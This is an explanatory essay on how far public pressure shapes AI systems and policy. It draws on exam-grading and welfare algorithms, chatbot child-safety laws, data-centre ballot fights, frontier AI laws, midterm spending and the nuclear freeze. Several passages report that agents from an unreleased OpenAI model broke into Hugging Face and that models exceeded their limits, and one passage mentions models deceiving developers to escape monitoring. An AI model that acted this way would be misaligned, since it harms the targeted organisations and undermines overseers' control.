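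The answer also depends on which rules a person thinks are necessary. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) tested six policies with the American public, including government safety tests, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. An earlier round of the research found that people supported all six whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. If policies like these would substantially reduce the risk of extinction, a campaigner doesn't need to hide her fear or persuade others to share it. She can say that she is afraid of superintelligence, that her neighbour is afraid for his children, and that both want companies to test their models. However, supporting a policy in a survey requires little commitment, as Battiston's petitions showed.

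Soares doesn't think such measures are enough. He wants the world to stop the race to superintelligence, and a law that protects children from chatbots wouldn't affect it. He thinks very little of the public pressure for such laws would carry over to stopping the race, and that a small campaign for the right policy would do more good than a large one for the wrong policy. He and Trippenbach's group could therefore accept all the message test results and still disagree, because they differ mainly over what would prevent extinction and only partly over what moves the public.

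His argument about time is harder to assess. If superintelligence is three years away, a campaign that needs ten years to get from chatbots to frontier AI will be too late. But urgency alone won't make people join a campaign about extinction, which was the theme least likely to move them in both tests that included it.

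## What public pressure changes in deployed AI systems

People who advise the public to focus on deployed systems assume that the public can change them. In August 2020, English school-leavers got the government to drop a grading algorithm in four days, while Australians who challenged an equally faulty welfare system waited almost three years. Both groups were right about the fault, so something else must explain why the Australians waited so much longer.

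When pressure works, it usually goes through five steps:

1. Someone notices a harm.
2. An identifiable person has suffered it and is willing to say so.
3. Campaigners name a body with the authority to stop it.
4. They demand a specific remedy.
5. The body gives way, or a court or legislature compels it.

### Where the steps fail

The first step fails when people don't know that a system judged them. Waging Nonviolence pointed out that many people don't realise how quickly AI is entering hiring, policing and health care. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested, learned that they had used facial recognition only because a detective remarked during questioning that the computer must have got it wrong.

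Even someone who knows about the software usually can't tell whether it treated them unfairly. Suppose a hiring program rejects 50 of every 100 qualified men and 60 of every 100 qualified women. Ten of those 60 women lost their chance because of the bias, but each woman sees only her own rejection, so she can't tell whether she is one of the ten. Someone has to compare many cases to find the pattern. A nurse who watches her hospital's software rank hundreds of patients can do that much more easily than any of the patients.

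The later steps can also fail. People who are in debt or out of work may not want to put their names to a public complaint. Responsibility is often split. The hospital bought its software from one company, which built it on another company's model, and each can refer the nurse to the next. An official who hears a demand for "fair AI" still doesn't know what to change. And an organization that would lose money or be embarrassed by giving in may refuse.

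### Four days in August

During the Covid pandemic, the British government cancelled England's 2020 A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. Teachers predicted each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, expected teachers to be generous, so it replaced most of the predictions with the output of a statistical model. The model calculated how many of each grade a school should get from the school's past results, adjusted for how well the current students had done in earlier exams. It then gave out the grades in rank order. If hardly anyone at a school had ever got an A in chemistry, its best chemist was unlikely to get one, however good she was. Ofqual kept the teachers' predictions for very small classes, which helped private schools because they have more small classes.

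Parliament's education committee warned in July that the system might be unfair to disadvantaged students, but Ofqual kept the model. Students received their results on 13 August, and about 39% of the grades were lower than their teachers had predicted. Students protested outside the education department, and lawyers prepared challenges. On 17 August the government announced that students could have the teacher's grade if it was higher.

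Every step toward the reversal was unusually easy. Hundreds of thousands of people learned on the same morning that a system had determined their grades, and they could ask their schools what grade the teacher had submitted. The teachers' grades were already available as a remedy, and using them cost the Treasury little. Scotland had made the same reversal six days earlier. We can't separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of the Scottish example and the legal threats, but expert warnings alone had not been enough.

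The remedy had drawbacks. It raised the share of A and A* grades from about 28% to about 38%, and popular universities suddenly had more qualified applicants than places.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was even simpler than Ofqual's model. From 2015, the government compared the fortnightly earnings welfare recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. When the two didn't match, it often divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

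A person could earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, correctly claim benefits while out of work for the other half, and still be sent a bill. The system averaged her A$26,000 income over the whole year and so assumed that she had earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. She then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were several years old.

The first four steps went quickly, but the fifth took until November 2019. By January 2017, people were collecting one another's stories under the name Not My Debt, newspapers were explaining the averaging error, and campaigners were calling on the government to stop.

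Members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled in 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. But the tribunal didn't publish those decisions, and the government didn't appeal against them or apply them to anyone else. When Madeleine Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the government wiped her debt, which left the court little to decide. Another recipient, Deanna Amato, won that November after the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. In May 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million on about 470,000 debts. A royal commission later called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

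People can know exactly what a system did to them and still fail for years to get it changed. Each successful challenge helped one person but left the rule in place. The government had far more to lose than Ofqual did, and its letters arrived at different times, so the people affected did not all find out on the same day, as students had on results day.

Neither system used modern machine learning. A journalist could check Robodebt's arithmetic with a calculator, which makes it an easier target than a chatbot.

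### Chatbots and children

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after forming a deep attachment to chatbots on Character.AI, a platform where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and other families followed. About a year later, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its bots. Giella (2026) reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company called these steps "extraordinary" and in many respects more conservative than those of its peers.

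In January 2026 Character.AI and Google settled Garcia's case and four others (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The parties did not announce the terms. Other companies learned that families would sue, but they did not learn what the law required of them because no court decided whether a chatbot had contributed to a death.

A law can cover the whole market. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a human. Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) reports that a few hours later he vetoed a stricter bill, which would have kept chatbots away from minors unless companies could ensure the bots would not encourage self-harm or hold sexual conversations.

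The following September, Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, who had confided in ChatGPT before his suicide. It replaces SB 243's rules on children with much stricter ones, set out in National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026). A company that lets children use a companion chatbot must assess the risks to them before it releases a new version. By default, a child can use the chatbot for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026) describes the law as the first in the country to require independent child-safety audits. OpenAI, which Raine's parents had sued, publicly supported the law on the day Newsom signed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI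 chatbots safer* (2026).

Officials also found harms without waiting for parents to notice them. *Character.AI Could Sell Millions of Private Chats* (Ryan, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general recorded 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of tests on Character.AI accounts registered to children aged 12 to 15. The tests may have predated the company's limit on under-18s, so they don't show that the limit failed.

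Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The lawsuits were probably not the only cause, since Ryan reports that the business had deteriorated after its founders returned to Google.

The bankruptcy created a new problem for the same children. The company put its platform up for sale together with private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Hong (2026) explains in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the proposed deal with the first bidder set no limits on how the buyer could use the chats or pass them on. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*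 that protecting the chats would not be enough, because the models themselves may derive from data the company had no right to collect.

*Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced that 40 attorneys general had asked the bankruptcy court for protections in any Character.AI sale. By late November, 42 opposed the terms. On 3 December, they sought a seven-day delay of a hearing on two sales worth $44.7 million in total (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*).

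Public pressure clearly changed these products, but most of it came from a few bereaved parents, their lawyers and elected officials. A member of the public with an hour to spare could have reported a harmful chat to an attorney general or asked a legislator to vote for a bill, but it is hard to say what difference either would have made.

### Data centres

Campaigns against data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other internet services, have given ordinary people a much larger role. In Upper Sandusky, a small city in Ohio, Smartland Energy proposed a $900 million project with a gas power plant that would sell electricity to a possible data centre next door. Residents filled public meetings until Smartland withdrew its zoning request. Lawyers at Conserve Ohio, a statewide campaign, then drafted an amendment to the city's charter that would ban data centres above 25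 megawatts.

Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* quotes an organiser, Angela Huffman, on how close the amendment came to missing the ballot. Officials accepted 192 of the campaign's 301 signatures. The campaigners had heard they needed 155, but then learned that the charter required 212. With hours left, they collected another 37 valid signatures, for a total of 229. If they had collected 18 fewer, the city would not have voted on the ban that November. Nearly 77% of voters approved it.

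In this case, an hour of one volunteer's time could plausibly have decided the outcome, which is rarely true of a letter to a legislator. The campaign's first step was also easy, because people can notice a planned power plant without statistical training.

Similar campaigns have spread fast. Data Center Watch, a research group that tracks the disputes and sells reports on them, counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March (*Q1 2026*, 2026). That roughly matched the whole of 2025. In the same quarter, Maine's House came within one vote of a statewide ban. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by the end of March. In the second quarter, the number of blocked or delayed projects fell to 45, worth $68 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition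 blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). These totals include delayed projects, which companies may still build.

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures, and 40 of the results favoured new limits or requirements, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects. Other counts are higher, partly because they cover different periods. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites at least 50 measures for the whole year. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, also removed three city commissioners who had approved a Meta data centre, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026).

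Many ballot measures restricting data centres apply only above a certain size or for a limited period, such as 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. In Ohio, projects with permits will largely go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) therefore overstates the results when it claims that voters everywhere except Harwood banned data centres or halted all planned ones.

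The national building boom has continued too. *Industry News & Trends Data Center Report* (Guckes and Bell, 2026) puts spending on data centre construction at $81.5 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. According to Construction Dive (2026), the number of planned and operating projects nearly tripled between March and August. Growth might have been faster without the opposition, but nobody has measured by how much. Local limits can also benefit companies with existing facilities, which face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents (National Law Review).

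### Is opposing a data centre engagement with AI?

Many opponents of data centres would say they aren't trying to change AI. Jamil Davis, an organiser in Florida, told Capital B that residents almost always brought up utility bills and data centres when he knocked on their doors. Huffman told WOWO she does not oppose AI in general. She objects to tax incentives for developers and to the public's limited say.

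In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Because the question combined the two, the result doesn't distinguish voters who were angry about their electricity bills from those who feared superintelligence.

Public engagement is about affecting AI, so someone who slows the construction of its infrastructure should still count, even if she only wanted a quiet street. So far the effect on AI is small. A town that bans a data centre doesn't change how any chatbot behaves, and the company can run the same model from another county. The campaigns address near-term harms from the AI industry, including noise, water use and higher bills, but they are poor evidence that the public can make a deployed system fairer or safer.

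### Do such victories extend to frontier AI?

People who campaign on concrete harms often hope that a narrow victory will lead to broader rules. Britain's Online Safety Act is probably their best example. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017 after seeing a lot of online material about self-harm and suicide. Her father began campaigning publicly in January 2019, and in 2022 a coroner found that the material had contributed to her death.

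The Act that Parliament passed in October 2023 covers much more than self-harm. Social media and search companies must also deal with illegal content such as fraud and terrorism. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine them up to 10% of worldwide revenue. In November 2024 Ofcom told companies that the Act already covered some chatbots, including ones that users create and share. In 2026, after people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, the government moved to bring the remaining chatbots under the Act.

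Molly's death gave force to a process that had already begun, as the government had published its first internet safety plans in October 2017, a month before she died. The duties to protect children did not take effect until July 2025, nearly eight years after her death. Still, once the Act existed, ministers could extend it to chatbots without designing a new system. The Act has also survived strong opposition, including a petition for repeal with more than half a million signatures.

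Other remedies had limited reach. The government withdrew the exam model without passing a general law on algorithms. Robert Williams won a settlement in 2024 that bars Detroit's police from arresting someone based solely on a facial recognition match, but it doesn't bind police elsewhere. San Francisco's ban on facial recognition did not result from his case, although Waging Nonviolence credits it, because the city passed the ban in May 2019, about eight months before his arrest. Robodebt might yet have a broader result, because the royal commission recommended a legal framework for automated government decisions and a body to audit them. More than a year later, the Australian government was still consulting on the framework.

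Nobody has counted how often narrow remedies expand, so the Online Safety Act shows only that it can happen. The Act also expanded by adding products and types of harmful content, which isn't enough to cover frontier AI. One test is whether each remedy would have covered the unreleased OpenAI model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

| Remedy | What it applies to | Would it have covered the unreleased model? |
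|---|---|---|
| Return to teachers' grades | England's exam grades in 2020 | No |
| Australian ruling on averaging | Welfare debts that the government calculated this way | No |
| Online Safety Act | Online services with users in Britain | No |
| Adam's Law | Companion chatbots available to users in California | No |
| Upper Sandusky's ban | Data centres above 25 megawatts in the city | Only by stopping a data centre that the model needed |

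The two child-safety laws apply once a company offers a product to the public. They don't cover a dangerous model that a company uses only internally, and adding more harms to the laws wouldn't change that. To cover internal use, legislators would need a rule that applies earlier, for example when a company trains a model above a certain size.

Child-safety laws could still help indirectly. Independent audits under Adam's Law may make legislators and companies more used to outside inspection. Education Week reports that Newsom signed Anthropic-backed bills on overseeing AI companies in the same week, including one on independent evaluation. The timing doesn't show that anger about chatbots helped pass them. An auditor who can judge whether a chatbot is safe for a teenager may also know little about whether an agent can escape from a test network.

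Data centre campaigns could affect frontier AI more directly, since companies need very large facilities to train the most capable models. Conserve Ohio wants the 2027 ballot to include a state constitutional amendment banning data centres above 25 megawatts. If many states did the same, training might slow, although companies could move to other states or abroad.

But this would be a side effect of a campaign about other concerns, and companies can address many of those without slowing down. Tom's Hardware reports that some are building their own power plants and that others have offered to offset residents' bills. A utility in Louisiana says its agreement to supply a Meta data centre will save other customers $20 billion over 20 years. If deals like this satisfy enough voters, much of the opposition could disappear without any change in the models companies train.

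## What public pressure changes in the rules for frontier AI

A nurse who wants a say in how OpenAI trains its next model can't complain about it as a customer, because the company hasn't released it. Her best chance is a law that covers training or internal use, so it matters a good deal whether legislators listen to people like her. The argument that she should concentrate on deployed systems leaves out legislation of this kind.

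Voters can replace elected officials at the next election, so officials try to guess what voters will reward. But officials learn very little from a vote about what a law should contain. They learn most of that from organised groups, which ask for meetings, draft bills and pay for campaigns, and industry does much more of this than its critics. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), a post by the head of CeSIA, a think tank that briefs officials on AI risk, cites a count of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held about AI in 2023. They met industry 84 times, civil society 12 times and academics once.

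### Do governments follow public opinion?

The best-known evidence that they don't comes from the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. In 2014 they published an analysis of 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to US policy between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among the affluent (those at the 90th percentile of income), recorded the positions of 43 interest groups, and checked whether the proposal took effect within four years.

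Gilens and Page found that the support of average citizens predicted policy fairly well on its own, but its effect fell to almost nothing once they accounted for the preferences of affluent people and interest groups. A policy change that one in five affluent people favoured was adopted about 18% of the time, compared with about 45% for one that four in five favoured. If they are right, a letter from an average citizen helps only when richer people want the same thing.

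The main difficulty is that affluent and middle-income people usually want the same policies. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, reports that the two groups' preferences correlate at 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. In earlier work, Gilens tried to get around this by looking only at proposals on which two groups' support differed by more than ten percentage points. On those proposals, policy seemed to follow only the preferences of the affluent.

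Enns argues that this step creates an illusion known as *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses in the combined data. Four invented policies show how it happens.

| Policy | Poor people in favour | Rich people in favour | Chance of becoming law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| B | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| C | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| D | 60% | 40% | 30% |

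The rich support policies A and B more than the poor do, and the poor support C and D more than the rich do. Within each pair, the policy with 20 points more support among the poor has a chance of success ten points higher. But across all four policies, support among the poor is unrelated to the chance of success. A and D have the same chance, although three times as many poor people want D. Support among the rich still predicts every result, so an analyst would conclude that only the rich influence the results.

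That could be correct, but the same numbers would appear if officials responded only to the poor while something else, such as business lobbying, raised the chances of A and B by 20 points. Enns found this kind of pattern in the real data. He concludes that nobody can use the data to tell which income group politicians follow, because the groups agree too often.

He then compared the public as a whole with interest groups, whose positions differ more from the public's. Both predicted policy. The coefficient for the public was somewhat larger than that for business groups (3.11 against 2.37), but the difference was not statistically significant. These results show only an association, and politicians also influence what the public thinks. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) had already stressed that Gilens and Page were making a claim about causes.

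Researchers have argued for a decade about whether the rich have more influence over policy than the middle class. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Enns found that policy ended up about where it would if politicians represented the middle class. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that it isn't enough for policy to match middle-class preferences by coincidence. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, are among several researchers who found much smaller differences between income groups than Gilens did.

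In an exchange he published in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires...”* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns how much the new criticism changes, since policies that the affluent like better still pass more often. Enns replied that if politicians had completely ignored most voters, the public could do nothing, but if they respond somewhat, more engagement could in theory have more influence.

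Both men accept that these surveys cannot measure the power of the very rich. The "affluent" household in the data had an income of about $155,000 in 2022 dollars, which two teachers might earn together. The people who pay for AI campaigns are billionaires. The study most often cited to show that politics is hopeless therefore provides little evidence about the nurse's most powerful opponents.

### Why salience might help

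Business seems to have the most influence when few people are watching. Culpepper (2010), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, studied the rules on company takeovers in Europe and Japan and concluded that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". He and the political scientist Taeku Lee have since argued, in Grossmann's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (2026), that corporate scandals can mobilise enough people to overcome big business.

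In The Loop's *Why does public opinion sometimes but not always affect policy making*, researchers summarise their study of education policy. They found that politicians feel obliged to respond when an issue is prominent and people agree on what they want. When an issue is prominent but opinion is split, the public can get it onto the agenda, but the governing parties decide what to do about it.

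In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws. Leicht writes in *Seductive Salience* that the ban's opponents ranged from artists in Nashville to people who fear extinction, and that they only had to agree that they disliked the ban. They agree much less about which rules they want instead.

### Letters, marches and members of parliament

A change in the rules may have come from insiders, such as researchers, company staff, donors and professional lobbyists, or from an incident that forced someone to act. We should rule out both explanations before crediting the public.

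By this test, the open letters of 2023 were mostly the work of insiders. They made the news because famous researchers signed them and because ChatGPT had already got people talking about AI. The first letter asked laboratories to stop training for six months, and none did. Elon Musk, who signed it, announced his own AI company that July. The letters probably helped persuade the British government to hold its AI Safety Summit, but ministers were also meeting the heads of the laboratories at the time.

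In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a more ambitious statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Well over 100,000 people eventually signed, including Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. No government has adopted the ban. The statement gave campaigners a simple common demand, but it added little to what pollsters already knew about public opinion. A month earlier, Gallup had found that 80% of American adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety even if AI developed more slowly, as Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*.

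Far fewer people have marched. In February 2026 a few hundred people marched past the offices of AI companies in King's Cross, London, in a protest its organisers described as one of the largest of its kind. The following month, a rally outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, by Transformer's estimate. It demanded, among other things, that chief executives promise to pause if everyone else did. There is no sign that either protest changed a rule. Protests of this size can recruit activists and get press coverage, but they can't show a politician that she will lose votes.

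ControlAI has had more success by going to politicians directly. By December 2025, more than 100 members of the two houses of the British Parliament had backed its campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Constituents could help by sending a short email, but ControlAI's staff did much of the work by briefing politicians in person. In Canada, a single employee persuaded MPs from several parties to sign the group's statement, and a series of parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*.

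These are real results for such a small organisation, but they are statements and hearings, not legislation. Labour promised binding regulation of the leading developers before it won the 2024 election, but in September 2026 the British government's *Artificial intelligence update* still listed no bill to introduce it. Backbenchers lose very little by signing a statement, and ministers control the timetable for legislation.

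### State laws on frontier developers

Some US states have passed binding rules. In 2024 California's legislature approved a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it, then asked a group of academics for advice. Wiener drew on their report for a narrower bill, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and Newsom signed in September 2025.

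SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a small amount for these companies.

Unlike the child-safety laws, SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from such use and send summaries of their assessments to the state. This part of the law was written for systems like the unreleased model behind the attack on Hugging Face. But in the version Newsom signed, a loss of control is a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, and lawyers could argue over whether the attack met its conditions.

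New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's.

Both laws came before the break-ins of 2026, so those incidents can't explain them. There is also little evidence of a popular campaign. Legislators with an unusual interest in the subject wrote the bills with help from specialised groups, including the youth organisation Encode. Polls had also found majority support for Wiener's first bill, but Newsom vetoed it. Public support probably made it safer for legislators to vote for these laws, but insiders decided what the laws contained.

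The public may have done more to protect the laws. If the Senate had kept the ban on state AI rules in July 2025, SB 53 might never have taken effect. Leicht says PauseAI contributed very little to the ban's defeat compared with the populist right. Many of the ban's opponents cared about children or musicians and had probably never heard of SB 53.

### Money and votes in 2026

The next test was the congressional elections in November 2026. Two networks of *super PACs*, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they stay formally independent of candidates, fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules to replace state laws, and Public First wanted stricter oversight. The table combines figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into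 2026 election* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Major donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

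The win rates don't tell us much, because Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats. The New York primary is more informative. Leading the Future chose Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first big target, and he lost in June. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, write that the technology industry's money defeated him. But his supporters at Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future did, so money alone doesn't explain the result.

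The two networks largely stopped spending after the primaries. They put $50.7 million into primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election, according to an analysis by The Intercept described in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The Intercept argues that the industry pulled back because it saw how voters felt about data centres and AI, which is what Culpepper's theory would predict.

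Some of the industry's allies also changed course. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then backed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's own employees objected to the campaign against Bores.

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Wiener won a seat in Congress, as did Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. But Democrats did well almost everywhere, including in races where AI hardly came up, and HR NEWS notes that AI did not yet rank high among the issues that decide people's votes. Many voters were angry about data centres, but they hadn't necessarily formed a view on how companies should test their models.

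The elections have not yet changed any federal rule. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and then the president's signature. NDTV Profit points out that this makes it much easier to block a law than to pass one. That difference helped defenders of state laws in 2025, and from now on it will mostly help the industry.

### The laboratories' pauses and the White House accord

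In the summer of 2026, AI labs did some of what the 2023 letter had asked for. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In late September, it paused training of its latest models after more of its agents misbehaved. Reuters then relayed a report that the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

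Incidents caused these pauses, and insiders decided how long they would last. Protesters had spent more than three years asking for a pause without getting one. OpenAI then imposed one about a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Public distrust may have made the incident more embarrassing, but the companies also had to consider lawsuits, regulators and their own alarmed staff.

The public's part in the White House accord is harder to judge. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an agreement on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Two weeks earlier Trump had dismissed the idea that AI needed guardrails. In between, Amodei publicly called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI disclosed further incidents. The signing came five weeks before an election, when AI was unpopular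 with voters. A president worried about votes might well want to be seen doing something about AI that placed little burden on the industry. That explanation is plausible, but so far the only evidence for it is the timing.

### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign is the closest precedent for ordinary people trying to reduce an existential risk. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Local groups took the idea to town meetings and then to the ballot. In June 1982 as many as a million people gathered in New York to support disarmament. That autumn, voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums.

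The House of Representatives passed a nuclear freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected one. In 1984 Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, lost 49 states to Ronald Reagan, who opposed it. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a freeze, but in 1987 they signed a treaty to destroy all their short- and medium-range ground-based missiles.

Historians disagree about how much credit the campaigners deserve for this. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a history of the disarmament movement, argues that protest in America and Europe pushed Reagan into negotiating. Paul Lettow stresses that Reagan already hated nuclear weapons and wanted to abolish them. Many others give most of the credit to Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985 and accepted terms that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. Some conservatives credit the arms build-up that the campaign tried to stop.

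Reagan took a noticeably softer tone towards Moscow in January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took power, so Gorbachev can't explain the change. But by then the freeze campaign had been growing for years, an election was coming, and a NATO exercise two months earlier had alarmed the Soviet leadership. Public pressure, an insider's convictions and a dangerous incident were all present, much as they were before the White House accord, so we can't tell from the dates which of them changed his tone.

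Some historians also think Reagan announced his missile defence plan in 1983 partly to take the initiative from the campaign. If so, public pressure helped produce a programme that later hindered arms talks.

The nuclear freeze campaign shows that people without technical training can turn a technical danger into a national issue within about two years. It is weaker evidence that they can get the policy they want. Freeze campaigners had some advantages over today's AI campaigners. Governments owned the weapons, the public knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and missile silos could be counted from satellite images. AI companies are private, and training a model looks much like any other work in a data centre.

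### What political will might be worth

Some people in AI safety believe the field already knows enough to reduce the danger and mainly lacks governments willing to act. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* supports this with an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control AI systems. Of the several levels of effort he describes, "Plan D" is roughly the present situation, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place. In "Plan A", governments slow development through a strong international agreement that they enforce. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A.

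These are one researcher's guesses, and he has already revised them. His later figure for Plan A is about 19%, which cuts the estimated benefit from 38 percentage points to 26. Nobody can check either number. The estimate also compares two scenarios and does not measure how far a campaign would move us from one towards the other.

Suppose a million people each gave one hour and together moved the world one hundredth of the way from Plan D to Plan A. If the benefit were proportional, each hour would remove about 1 part in 120 million of the risk on Greenblatt's first figures, or 1 in 170 million on his later ones. In the earlier example of the nurse, political pressure had to remove 1 part in 100 million to do as much good as a complaint. So even someone who accepts these high risk estimates could find the two about equally useful. If the same million hours moved the world a tenth of the way,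 political pressure would do much more good.

The post, too, appeals mainly to advocates rather than the public, urging them to hold repeated conversations with the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers and their advisers. By its count, 40 members of Congress have publicly discussed loss of control or human-level AI, but only about three push for safety when doing so hurts them. It treats public pressure as a separate way to make inaction politically damaging, and doesn't say which approach matters more. An ordinary person can help inform policymakers by answering an open consultation, where a submission that mentions extinction will stand out because few do.

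The post also warns against waiting for a disaster to persuade people, arguing that they learn from an incident only if they already know what it would mean and what to do next. Later events are mixed evidence for this. The Hugging Face attack led to pauses and a presidential accord within three months, faster than any campaign had managed. But the accord is voluntary, and the attack might have led to more if a bill had been ready.

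### What a mass movement might break

In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht extends his case against a mass movement, arguing that once an AI issue becomes prominent, the outcome depends more on the general political mood than on the quality of the policy. He expects people to blame AI if unemployment rises for any reason, and politicians to attach the subject to whatever they were already fighting about. He thinks popular pressure works for stopping a proposal, or for a goal such as redistribution that has no chance without it. For frontier safety, where a slightly wrong rule can do harm, he would rather experts and industry compromise while few people are paying attention.

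Leicht's example of what goes wrong is a bill by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt construction of AI data centres. Sanders had met Soares and Yudkowsky in February 2026, and safety advocates welcomed his interest. Leicht calls the bill incoherent and says even sympathisers defend it only as a way to send a message. Heavy-handed rules can also backfire, for example if a law makes it hard to release a model and a company may then keep its best systems for internal use, where outsiders know least about them.

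This is a reasonable worry about drafting, but experts working with little public involvement have also produced weak law, or none. Specialists and a cautious governor negotiated SB 53 this way, and it has a $1 million fine and a definition of loss of control that requires an injury. Britain had the low-key, expert discussion that Leicht recommends and has no frontier AI law. He acknowledges that his approach depends on industry being willing to compromise, and that its refusal gives advocates a good reason to turn to the public.

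One of Leicht's older objections, from September 2025, was that a safety movement would lack a single large demand like the one that united the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. That objection has lost some force, because the superintelligence statement supplied such a demand a month later. A demand not to build something goes out of date more slowly than a threshold of computing power, and the freeze campaign kept the same demand for years. Leicht could reply that an easily remembered demand may still be bad policy, and he expects a popular campaign for a pause to fail.

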